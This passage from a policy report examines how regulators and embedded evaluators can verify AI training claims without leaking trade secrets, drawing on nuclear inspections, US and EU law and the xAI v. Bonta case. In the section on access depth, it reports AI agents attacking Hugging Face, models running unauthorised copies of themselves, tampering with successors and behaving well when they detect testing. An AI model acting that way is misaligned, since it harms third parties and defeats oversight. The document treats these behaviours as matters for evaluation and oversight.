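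OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some figures on the length of the transcripts and some context about how it had trained the internal model. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The team says that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. The team stands by its findings, but admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement while drafting and editing. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this, because it would depend less on invitations.

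### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The negotiations that followed were largely about secrecy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

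Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators are to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

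The independent evaluators at Anthropic still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. This would affect checks of the example's 10^26 limit, because the number of parameters is part of the architecture. The evaluators would need special approval to see that number, or would have to calculate the total compute from chip-hours and utilisation.

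Anthropic's other evaluators see less. Those on the lowest of its three tiers of access investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on this tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties.

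OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives many of the terms in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers.
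- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to samples from its checkpoints and to monitoring records. OpenAI intends to have it assess the company's monitoring as well.
- Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, which, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains, the company runs after the main training.

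OpenAI presented these agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz welcomes them but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and approves in advance what Transluce can see. The article's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism.

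Apollo's assignment resembles verifying a compliance claim, because its evaluators test stated claims about training and must say which questions they could not answer. The METR assessment covers one run that OpenAI has identified. Neither arrangement lets an evaluator search for runs that the company has not declared. The main advantage of a government with access to chip and power records is that it can search for such runs.

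### A joint inspectorate

No joint inspectorate for AI exists, but Argentina and Brazil have run one for nuclear material since 1991. Their agency, ABACC, sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. This gives each government direct evidence about the other, which a private evaluator admitted by one company cannot supply. But the inspectors come from the rival's nuclear sector, so they understand what they see and may know who at home would find it useful.

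Brazil's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency over the Brazilian uranium enrichment plant at Resende suggests one way to handle this. In 2004, Brazil refused to let the agency's inspectors see the plant's centrifuges, citing commercial secrets. The two sides eventually agreed to keep the centrifuges largely hidden but let inspectors examine the pipes and connections around them and account for the uranium. The inspectors could then find out where the uranium went, which was what they needed to know, without learning how the centrifuges worked.

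### Routes to a competitor

The most familiar way for confidential data to leak is through people who change jobs. In 2015, the audit firm KPMG hired an inspector from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors. He brought confidential documents with him, and former colleagues at the board later passed on lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff revised the files for some of those audits, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak helped KPMG cheat on its inspections rather than helping a competitor catch up. The equivalent in AI verification would be a developer learning a random challenge in advance.

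Developers' own employees pose the same risk even when training isn't verified. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files on AI technology while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The relevant measure is therefore how much evaluators add to this existing risk.

Contractors with several clients can pass on secrets without changing jobs. In Australia, a partner at PwC helped the Treasury design rules against tax avoidance by multinational companies and shared the confidential plans with colleagues, who used them to win business from companies the rules would affect. A similar conflict could arise when an AI evaluator assesses several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer supplied internal models and non-public information about their capabilities,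 internal monitoring and the pace of progress. METR wrote each developer a private report and published only what that developer approved. There is no public case of an AI evaluator passing one developer's secrets to another, so this risk is still conjecture.

Intruders can steal records from the organisations that receive them. In late 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. Hackers also broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016, and traders made at least $4 million using the unpublished company results stolen from it. METR, a small AI evaluator, disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its infrastructure in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

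When agencies share training records, attackers have more places to steal them from. By November 2026, OpenAI faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI laboratories and a lawsuit by California, while CAISI tested its models. If each body kept its own copy of a training record, the record would be only as safe as the least secure system holding it. The extra copies would increase exposure, but it is conjecture that a competitor would obtain the record from an agency's files.

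More evidence supports the fear that a state will pass secrets to its own companies. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, to benefit Chinese competitors. China denied it. The US Trade Representative reported in 2018 that foreign companies complained of having to give technical details to Chinese licensing panels with links to their rivals. These are accusations by a government with a stake in the dispute, and the first concerns theft rather than inspection. But a developer would fear similar conduct from a rival state's inspectors, and American inspectors would face the same suspicion in China.

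Competitors can also learn secrets from published documents, even redacted ones. During the Federal Trade Commission's case against Microsoft in 2023, readers of a Sony document could make out figures covered with a marker pen, which showed that two Sony games had cost about $220 million and $212 million to develop. OpenAI's redactions in the METR report suggest that it considered even the lengths of transcripts informative. Nobody has shown that a rival learned anything useful from the report, but the earlier calculation of a hidden data ratio from chip numbers and training time shows how a rival could deduce a secret from other figures.

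### How long a leaked secret is useful

A leak matters most if a competitor can use the information immediately and would otherwise have needed years to get it. The table gives rough estimates for the main items.

| Leaked item | What a competitor could do with it | How fast its value fades |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it or remove its safeguards within days | Over a year or two, as better models appear |
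| Training code and methods | Improve its next model, after some weeks or months of adaptation | Over about a year, as others find or publish the same methods |
| Data proportions and hyperparameters | Skip expensive experiments | Within one or two generations of models |
| Raw chains of thought | Train its own model to imitate the reasoning | Within about one generation |
| Unrepaired security flaws | Attack the model or its users at once | When the developer repairs them |
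| Dates of future runs | Time its own releases and announcements | On the day of release |
| Total training compute | Compare budgets | It has little to lose, since outsiders can often estimate the figure |

At $2 per chip-hour, the example's run would cost about $86 million, and its final weights would fit on a portable drive. If the computation needed to match the model fell by two-thirds each year, someone who stole the weights would save $86 million of computing at first, about $29 million after one year, and less than $10 million after two. The developer's spending on failed experiments and staff would add to the weights' initial value.

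A model may stay dangerous for longer than it stays commercially valuable. A model that can help plan a cyberattack keeps that ability when a better model comes out, although defenders may have improved by then. Safeguards for weights should therefore last longer than commercial value alone would justify.

Some secrets are also easier to remember than others. An evaluator could not memorise a single layer of a large model, but could easily remember that a certain change to the learning rate made training 20% cheaper. Controls on copying therefore protect weights well but do little to protect ideas. If a company worries that its evaluators will later work for a competitor, showing them a short description of a new method may be a bigger risk than giving them access to the model itself.

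### The dispute over depth

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside audits fail without deep access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies a similar argument to the accidents of 2026. Until recently, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. By then, the model may already have caused harm inside the company, for instance by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't test by questioning a model. And a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo sells evaluations and has since joined OpenAI's programme, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the July incident supports the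 argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test before release would have missed them.

Developers reply that every recipient of their data is another place from which their secrets could be stolen. For example, if each organisation with a copy of the training record had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year, ten such organisations would have an 18% chance of at least one loss. Developers also point out that there are few qualified evaluators, who may work with several competitors in succession.

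This reply is a much stronger objection to sending out copies than to letting people read records on the developer's own machines. METR's six people at Anthropic use company hardware, so their access need not create more copies, and it adds only six readers at a company with thousands of employees. The remaining concern is that they will remember what they read, and Anthropic has addressed it by withholding the architecture from them.

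Developers can also use secrecy to avoid criticism. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property. No general rule can settle these cases, but a narrow compliance claim makes them rarer. An evaluator asked to find any danger in a model has reason to look at almost everything, while one asked whether a run used less than 10^26 operations has no reason to read the reinforcement learning code unless the operation count depends on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) moves towards this narrower scope by organising assessments around the developer's specific safety claims. It warns that evaluations may still achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not affect decisions.

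The case for deep access is therefore strongest when a rule concerns how a developer trains a model, or when a check has failed and the cause is unknown. It is weaker for a routine check of a total. In both cases, a developer can allow deep access without allowing copying.

### Practical safeguards

Viewing records on site is the most useful safeguard, because it prevents bulk copying without limiting what an evaluator may read. However, it makes the evaluator depend on the developer's equipment, as Wijk and colleagues found. The evaluator could reduce this dependence by bringing its own analysis software, which the developer would inspect on arrival and keep afterwards.

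A contractor with several clients can combine less of their information if it assigns a separate team to each. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. According to Reuters, the parties have also discussed forbidding people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave each developer with a different evaluator and make comparisons such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* very difficult. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, so a rule that excluded any of them would leave few others to do the work.

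Cooling-off periods make people wait before taking certain jobs. For a year after leaving the government, a senior US bank examiner may not work for a bank he or she recently supervised. That rule guards against favouritism towards the inspected bank. To keep inspectors from taking what they learned to a developer's competitors, an AI rule would also have to cover jobs at those competitors. The estimates above suggest a wait of about a year for people who have read training methods, and none for those who saw only totals. Few good engineers would become inspectors unless someone paid them during the wait.

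Keeping data for less time reduces what an intruder can find. If an evaluator deletes its working copies when a 60-day investigation ends, the copies are exposed for about one-thirtieth as long as they would be in a five-year archive. Deletion doesn't have to make later disputes harder to resolve, as long as the verifier keeps the commitment to each record and the developer keeps the record itself.

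Access logs let a developer see who opened which files. An evaluator who needed 50 files and opened 5,000 would have to explain why. But a dishonest developer reading the logs live would also see what the evaluator suspects and have time to prepare an excuse. It would be better to record every access immediately but release the log to the developer only after the check, and to let an independent person stop unusual downloads in the meantime.

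Supervising conversations is harder to justify. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having laboratory employees watch evaluators as they work, while METR wants private interviews with staff. Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said in a public post, reported by CNBC, that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Observers could watch evaluators handle files but leave the room for interviews, and a written list could specify which technical subjects employees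 may not discuss.

These safeguards rely on courts and professional reputations, so they suit domestic regulation far better than agreements between rival states. A company can sue an evaluator who breaks a cooling-off rule, but not a foreign inspector who reports to their own country's intelligence service. Inspectors from a rival state should therefore work as inspectors did at Resende, checking what enters and leaves without seeing the developer's methods.

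## Laws that protect or release what developers disclose

Cooling-off periods, access logs and secrecy agreements work only if a law or contract lets somebody enforce them. Law also determines what a developer has to disclose and whether the official who receives it may pass it on. The main statutes on AI developers mostly require documents about models, and give officials much less access to training records than the checks described above would need.

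### What developers must disclose

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Under Annex XI, the documentation covers the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, where the data came from and how it was cleaned, the number of data points, and the number of computing operations used in training. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter, less detailed document.

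The public receives only a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, developers name their main public datasets, list the internet domains they collected the most text from, and give the amount of data in broad bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, but it must state its purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, if necessary with access to source code. A developer that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover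 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's rules require developers to disclose less about models they use only internally. Kwon and Casper note that developers must give regulators detailed reports on models they place on the market, while the main document covering internal systems is a high-level safety framework. Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

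California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any such assessment of models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

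A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years, so the state has something to examine if it later doubts the redaction. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive risk summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify the summaries.

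New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legal requirement for audits could considerably strengthen an auditor's position, because a company could not avoid scrutiny by withdrawing its invitation.

In the example with the 10^26 limit, the developer used 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so this run alone would not bring it under SB 53. But the developer would come under the EU's strictest rules, because the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". If the run had started from an older model that had already used 5 × 10^25 operations, California would count the operations for both, and the total of 1.22 × 10^26 would bring the developer under SB 53.

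California's other statute, AB 2013, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their website. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, any cleaning, any copyrighted or personal material, and the dates of collection. The law applies to companies of any size and covers systems released as far back as January 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no provision for redacting trade secrets.

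AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, California's attorney general can enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition. AB 2013 does not require developers to publish weights, architecture or the datasets themselves.

### After officials receive the data

In the United States, anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. For decades, courts usually held that information companies were required to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect such information in the future.

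The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much individual shops earned from food stamps. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

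This makes it much easier to withhold a developer's records. Under the old test, someone had to explain how a rival would use, for example, the number of tokens in a training run, whereas now it mainly matters whether the developer keeps that number secret. However, a 2016 amendment generally allows an agency to withhold information only if the agency foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Judges have disagreed about how much of the old inquiry into competitive harm this restores.

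Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a company's confidential information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act adds that requirement. A federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses the job. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under this Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their data. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn a company before releasing its data and to consider its objections. A developer can therefore usually contest a deliberate release, but it gets no warning of a leak.

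The Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal staff. State officials and most outside auditors are instead bound by state law or their contracts, so a file may have weaker protection once a federal agency sends it to a state or a contractor. Transfers between federal agencies are safer because the same penalties apply to staff at both. SB 53 addresses this problem in California by exempting incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public-records law. It also directs officials to weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing incident reports to other agencies.

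*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) addresses when the government must pay for revealing a secret. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets in such data are property, so the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take them for public use without fair compensation. Whether a disclosure amounted to a taking depended largely on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data:

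- Before October 1972, the law gave no explicit guarantee of secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it.
- From then until September 1978, companies could mark material as a trade secret and the law barred the agency from disclosing it. Disclosure of that material could be a taking.
- After 1978, the law stated openly how the agency could use and release the data. A company that submitted data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell its product, had no claim.

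A legislature that wants to publish some training data should say so before it collects the data. If it promises secrecy and later decides to publish, it may have to compensate developers for what they submitted under that promise.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it when they no longer need it. European authorities may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. Under a separate law on public access to documents, EU institutions must refuse requests that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 has no equivalent test,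 so a danger to the public does not by itself entitle an American requester to a developer's confidential records.

### xAI's case against California

The most detailed public argument about what a competitor would learn from training data comes from a lawsuit by xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short disclosure that it says contains no trade secrets. In January it asked the court to block enforcement of the law while the case continued.

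xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identifies trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It gives legal data as an example of why sources matter. Many developers might use court websites, but one that also used the Government Publishing Office, or assembled its own collection of legal briefs, could train a better model. Competitors that learned of a missing source would immediately try to acquire it. The size of a dataset would help them judge what they lacked, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI considers most useful.

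Some of these claims are stronger than others. The name of an unusual source is immediately valuable because a rival can get the data too. A detailed description of cleaning methods could save a rival some experiments. The total size of a dataset helps a rival much less. A rival that learns it has 5 trillion fewer tokens than xAI still doesn't know which tokens to look for, although it can combine the number with other facts to estimate the size of xAI's model.

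xAI raises three constitutional objections on this basis. The first, which relies on *Monsanto*, is that a trade secret's value lies in the owner's right to exclude others, so a law that forces publication destroys the property, and California offers no compensation. xAI adds that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and had no reason to expect such a law.

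The timing helps xAI's case for only some of its models. It released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, when xAI knew that disclosure was a condition of offering them in California. xAI's position with these later models resembles Monsanto's after 1978, but imperfectly. Monsanto received a licence to sell a dangerous product, and the Supreme Court suggested in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that permission to sell ordinary goods is not a special benefit for which the government can make an owner give up property.

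xAI's second objection is that the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a closely fitted law. xAI argues that AB 2013 would fail even a milder test, because consumers care how well a model works and lack the expertise to learn anything from its datasets. In its view, competitors are the only likely beneficiaries. It also objects that the law exempts systems used solely for security, aircraft operation or national defence, and so favours some kinds of content over others.

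The third objection is that the statute is vague. It doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of 12 topics is not exhaustive. xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long, or whether a simple yes would answer the question about copyrighted material. The uncertainty might lead a cautious developer to reveal more than the law requires.

California replied that AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose any trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). On appeal, the state described the summaries as factual information that helps people choose between products, and called them "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). American courts give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech.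 According to Popular AI, the state also argues that the information helps people see where a system's biases and limitations might come from, and that xAI hasn't named a specific secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning. He found that xAI had the right to sue, because it had complied only partly and the state had not ruled out enforcement, but that its trade secret claim was too general. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets in principle.

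The judge considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. He did not accept that the information would be useless to all consumers. The evidence on whether the law went too far was still thin. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but that was not enough for an injunction. He also found the vagueness claim premature, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

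xAI appealed, and the district court paused its proceedings. In July, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief supporting transparency, on the ground that large companies control what the public can learn about systems it increasingly relies on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Even a ruling for California would settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

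Other developers' conduct weakens xAI's case without disproving it. Hattingh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries. OpenAI's, as Popular AI describes it, groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. A rival would learn very little from that list, and a verifier could not use it to establish whether a particular training run contained banned text. So far the case has tested only the state's power to require a vague public description. A demand for exact records under a promise of secrecy would raise much less of a takings problem, because the developer would keep its secret from competitors.

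### Secrecy under arms-control treaties

Treaty inspectors need different rules, because they work for an international body and often have immunity from national courts. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex makes the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) primarily responsible for protecting what inspectors learn. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs, and staff may see only what their duties require. The OPCW classifies sensitive information as restricted, protected or highly protected, according to how much damage disclosure would do.

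Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends, considerably longer than the year or so for which most training methods keep their value. The organisation must give a country at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about that country's sites. A state that expects an AI inspector to report to a rival's intelligence service would want at least this much warning.

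If a member state alleges a breach, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. He or she can discipline the employee and, for a serious breach, waive the employee's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the organisation. But under the annex, the OPCW itself is not liable for its staff's breaches, so a company whose process leaked could have no claim against the organisation even if the inspector were dismissed.

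The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must also limit its demands for information to the minimum and protect commercial secrets. Under its standard agreement for checking civilian nuclear material, if a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the agency can examine the documents on the state's premises and leave them there, provided they stay available for later examination. A verifier of AI training could adopt this rule almost unchanged, using cryptographic commitments to show that nobody had altered the documents between visits.

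The IAEA may give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it, but not to other states or the public. It can publish summaries about nuclear material only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. A later model agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires a secrecy system that includes handling rules, employment conditions and procedures for breaches. The board reviews this system periodically.

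States can also reject individual inspectors. In 2010, Iran barred two from the country, accusing them of filing a false report and disclosing information prematurely. The IAEA stood by its report and its staff. This right gives a state some protection when no court can help it, but the state can also use it to remove inspectors who find too much. An AI agreement could let states reject listed inspectors in advance, and limit how many they may reject once an investigation has begun.

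### One number under each law

The developer in the example trained on 30 trillion tokens and would prefer to keep that number secret. The table shows what could happen to the number under each set of rules. The treaty rows assume an agreement on AI training that copies the existing rules for chemical weapons or nuclear material.

| Rules | Could officials demand the exact number? | Could the developer withhold it from the public? | With whom could officials share it? | What would the public see? |
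|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as part of the technical documentation | Yes, except for the broad band | National authorities; foreign regulators under a secrecy agreement | "More than 10 trillion tokens" |
| California's AB 2013 | The law requires publication, and a range will do | Probably, by giving a range | Anyone, once the developer has posted it | A range |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Not as a routine disclosure; perhaps in an investigation | Yes, by redaction if it appears in a published document | Other agencies, if it forms part of an incident report | Normally nothing |
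| Voluntary submission to a US federal agency | No | Usually, under Exemption 4 | Other federal agencies, whose staff face the same penalties | Normally nothing |
| Treaty with OPCW rules | Only if the agreed check needs it | Yes, by having it classified | Member states, as far as they need it to judge compliance | Nothing without the state's consent |
| Treaty with IAEA rules | Only if necessary, and possibly on site | Yes | The governing board and staff who need it | At most an agreed summary |

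An auditor under Illinois's law would have reason to ask for the number of tokens only to check a statement that depends on it, such as a total for training compute. Under either treaty, the inspected state could argue that a compute limit requires only proof that N × D (parameters times tokens) is below the bound calculated earlier. The minimum-information rule would then entitle the state to withhold D, as long as it could prove in another way that N × D is below the bound.

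Publishing a range for the number of training tokens also helps hide the model's parameter count. As shown earlier, a rival could estimate from chips and training time that the run used 6.9 to 7.7 × 10^25 operations. If the developer publishes the exact figure of 30 trillion tokens, the rival can divide the operations by six times the number of tokens and conclude that the model has between 383 billion and 428 billion parameters, close to the true 400 billion. With a published range of 20 to 40 trillion tokens, the rival could narrow the count only to between about 290 billion and 640 billion. From the EU's top band, the rival could conclude only that the model has fewer than about 1.3 trillion parameters.

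AB 2013 also refers to "data points", which a developer might interpret as documents. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens could report 30 billion data points, and readers who didn't know the average length couldn't work out the token count. This supports xAI's complaint that the term is unclear, but it also shows that a developer can comply without revealing the token count, which is what it most wants to hide. A regulator checking a compute limit would have to ask for tokens, and count text twice if it was used in training twice.

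### What penalties and secrecy laws cannot do

Most of these protections take effect after someone has revealed the secret. A court can imprison an official, award damages or order a competitor to stop using a stolen method, but it can't make engineers forget it. A developer may also struggle to prove that a rival learned the method from an inspection when the rival could have discovered it independently. Rules that reduce the information verifiers collect, or keep that information on the developer's premises, therefore protect developers better than heavier penalties would.

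National law offers even less protection against a foreign inspector. Immunity may prevent prosecution, and the inspector's own government may have ordered the leak. Even if an international organisation waives immunity, the inspector's home state can refuse to hand them over. The injured state can expel inspectors or suspend its cooperation, but this also ends the checks it wanted the other side to undergo. Rival states therefore have to rely mainly on managed access and automated checks.

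Secrecy laws can also protect a developer that is hiding a danger. *Argus Leader* makes this easier, since a company can satisfy much of the test by keeping the information private. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that officials should not accept secrecy claims at face value. They treat organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people as agents of the public, whose interests may differ from the public's. A company may therefore invoke trade secrecy for its own benefit, even when this harms the public.

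Their proposed test starts with how often an algorithm makes mistakes and whom those mistakes affect, which reveals no trade secret. Large differences between social groups, or a marked imbalance between kinds of error, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The company could rebut that presumption by explaining the pattern. Disclosure would then proceed in stages, with different details for the people affected, the public and specialist reviewers. Cofone and Strandburg think regulators can usually require the characteristics of training data and the main design parameters without harming innovation.

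That last claim conflicts directly with xAI's. Much of the disagreement disappears if a confidential reader can receive the exact sources while the public receives categories. The test needs adapting because Cofone and Strandburg designed it for decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, and a training run has no comparable error rates for different groups. A failed check, an unexplained gap in chip-hours or a serious incident could serve the same purpose as those error rates, because each gives officials a reason for suspicion without first revealing the developer's methods.

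American chemicals law offers a working precedent for the rest. Since 2016, companies that claim secrecy under the Toxic Substances Control Act have generally had to justify the claim when they submit the information. For most kinds of claim, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews at least a quarter of those submitted. Protection usually lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again, though ten years would be far too long for most AI training secrets. Companies generally cannot use the law to conceal health and safety studies, but they may still protect details of manufacturing processes.

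A test for AI developers could combine these rules with Judge Bernal's demand for specifics. The developer would identify the exact item it wants to protect, show that it is not already common knowledge, and explain what a competitor could do with it. An official would then decide whether giving a range, answering yes or no, or showing the item to a reader in confidence would meet the public need. The developer in the example could keep its exact token count out of public documents, but would have no good argument against publishing a wide range or showing the number to a domestic regulator that is checking a compute limit. It could not use the same claim to withhold evidence that its training data contained banned cyberattack code, although the regulator might reasonably keep the code itself from the public.

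Somebody other than the developer has to judge whether redactions are justified. Under SB 53, developers make their own redactions and describe the reasons, and the public can't check whether those descriptions are fair. The state could have an independent reviewer compare a random sample of redactions with the full versions, which developers must keep for five years. The reviewer would publish only how many were justified, so the review wouldn't harm honest developers.
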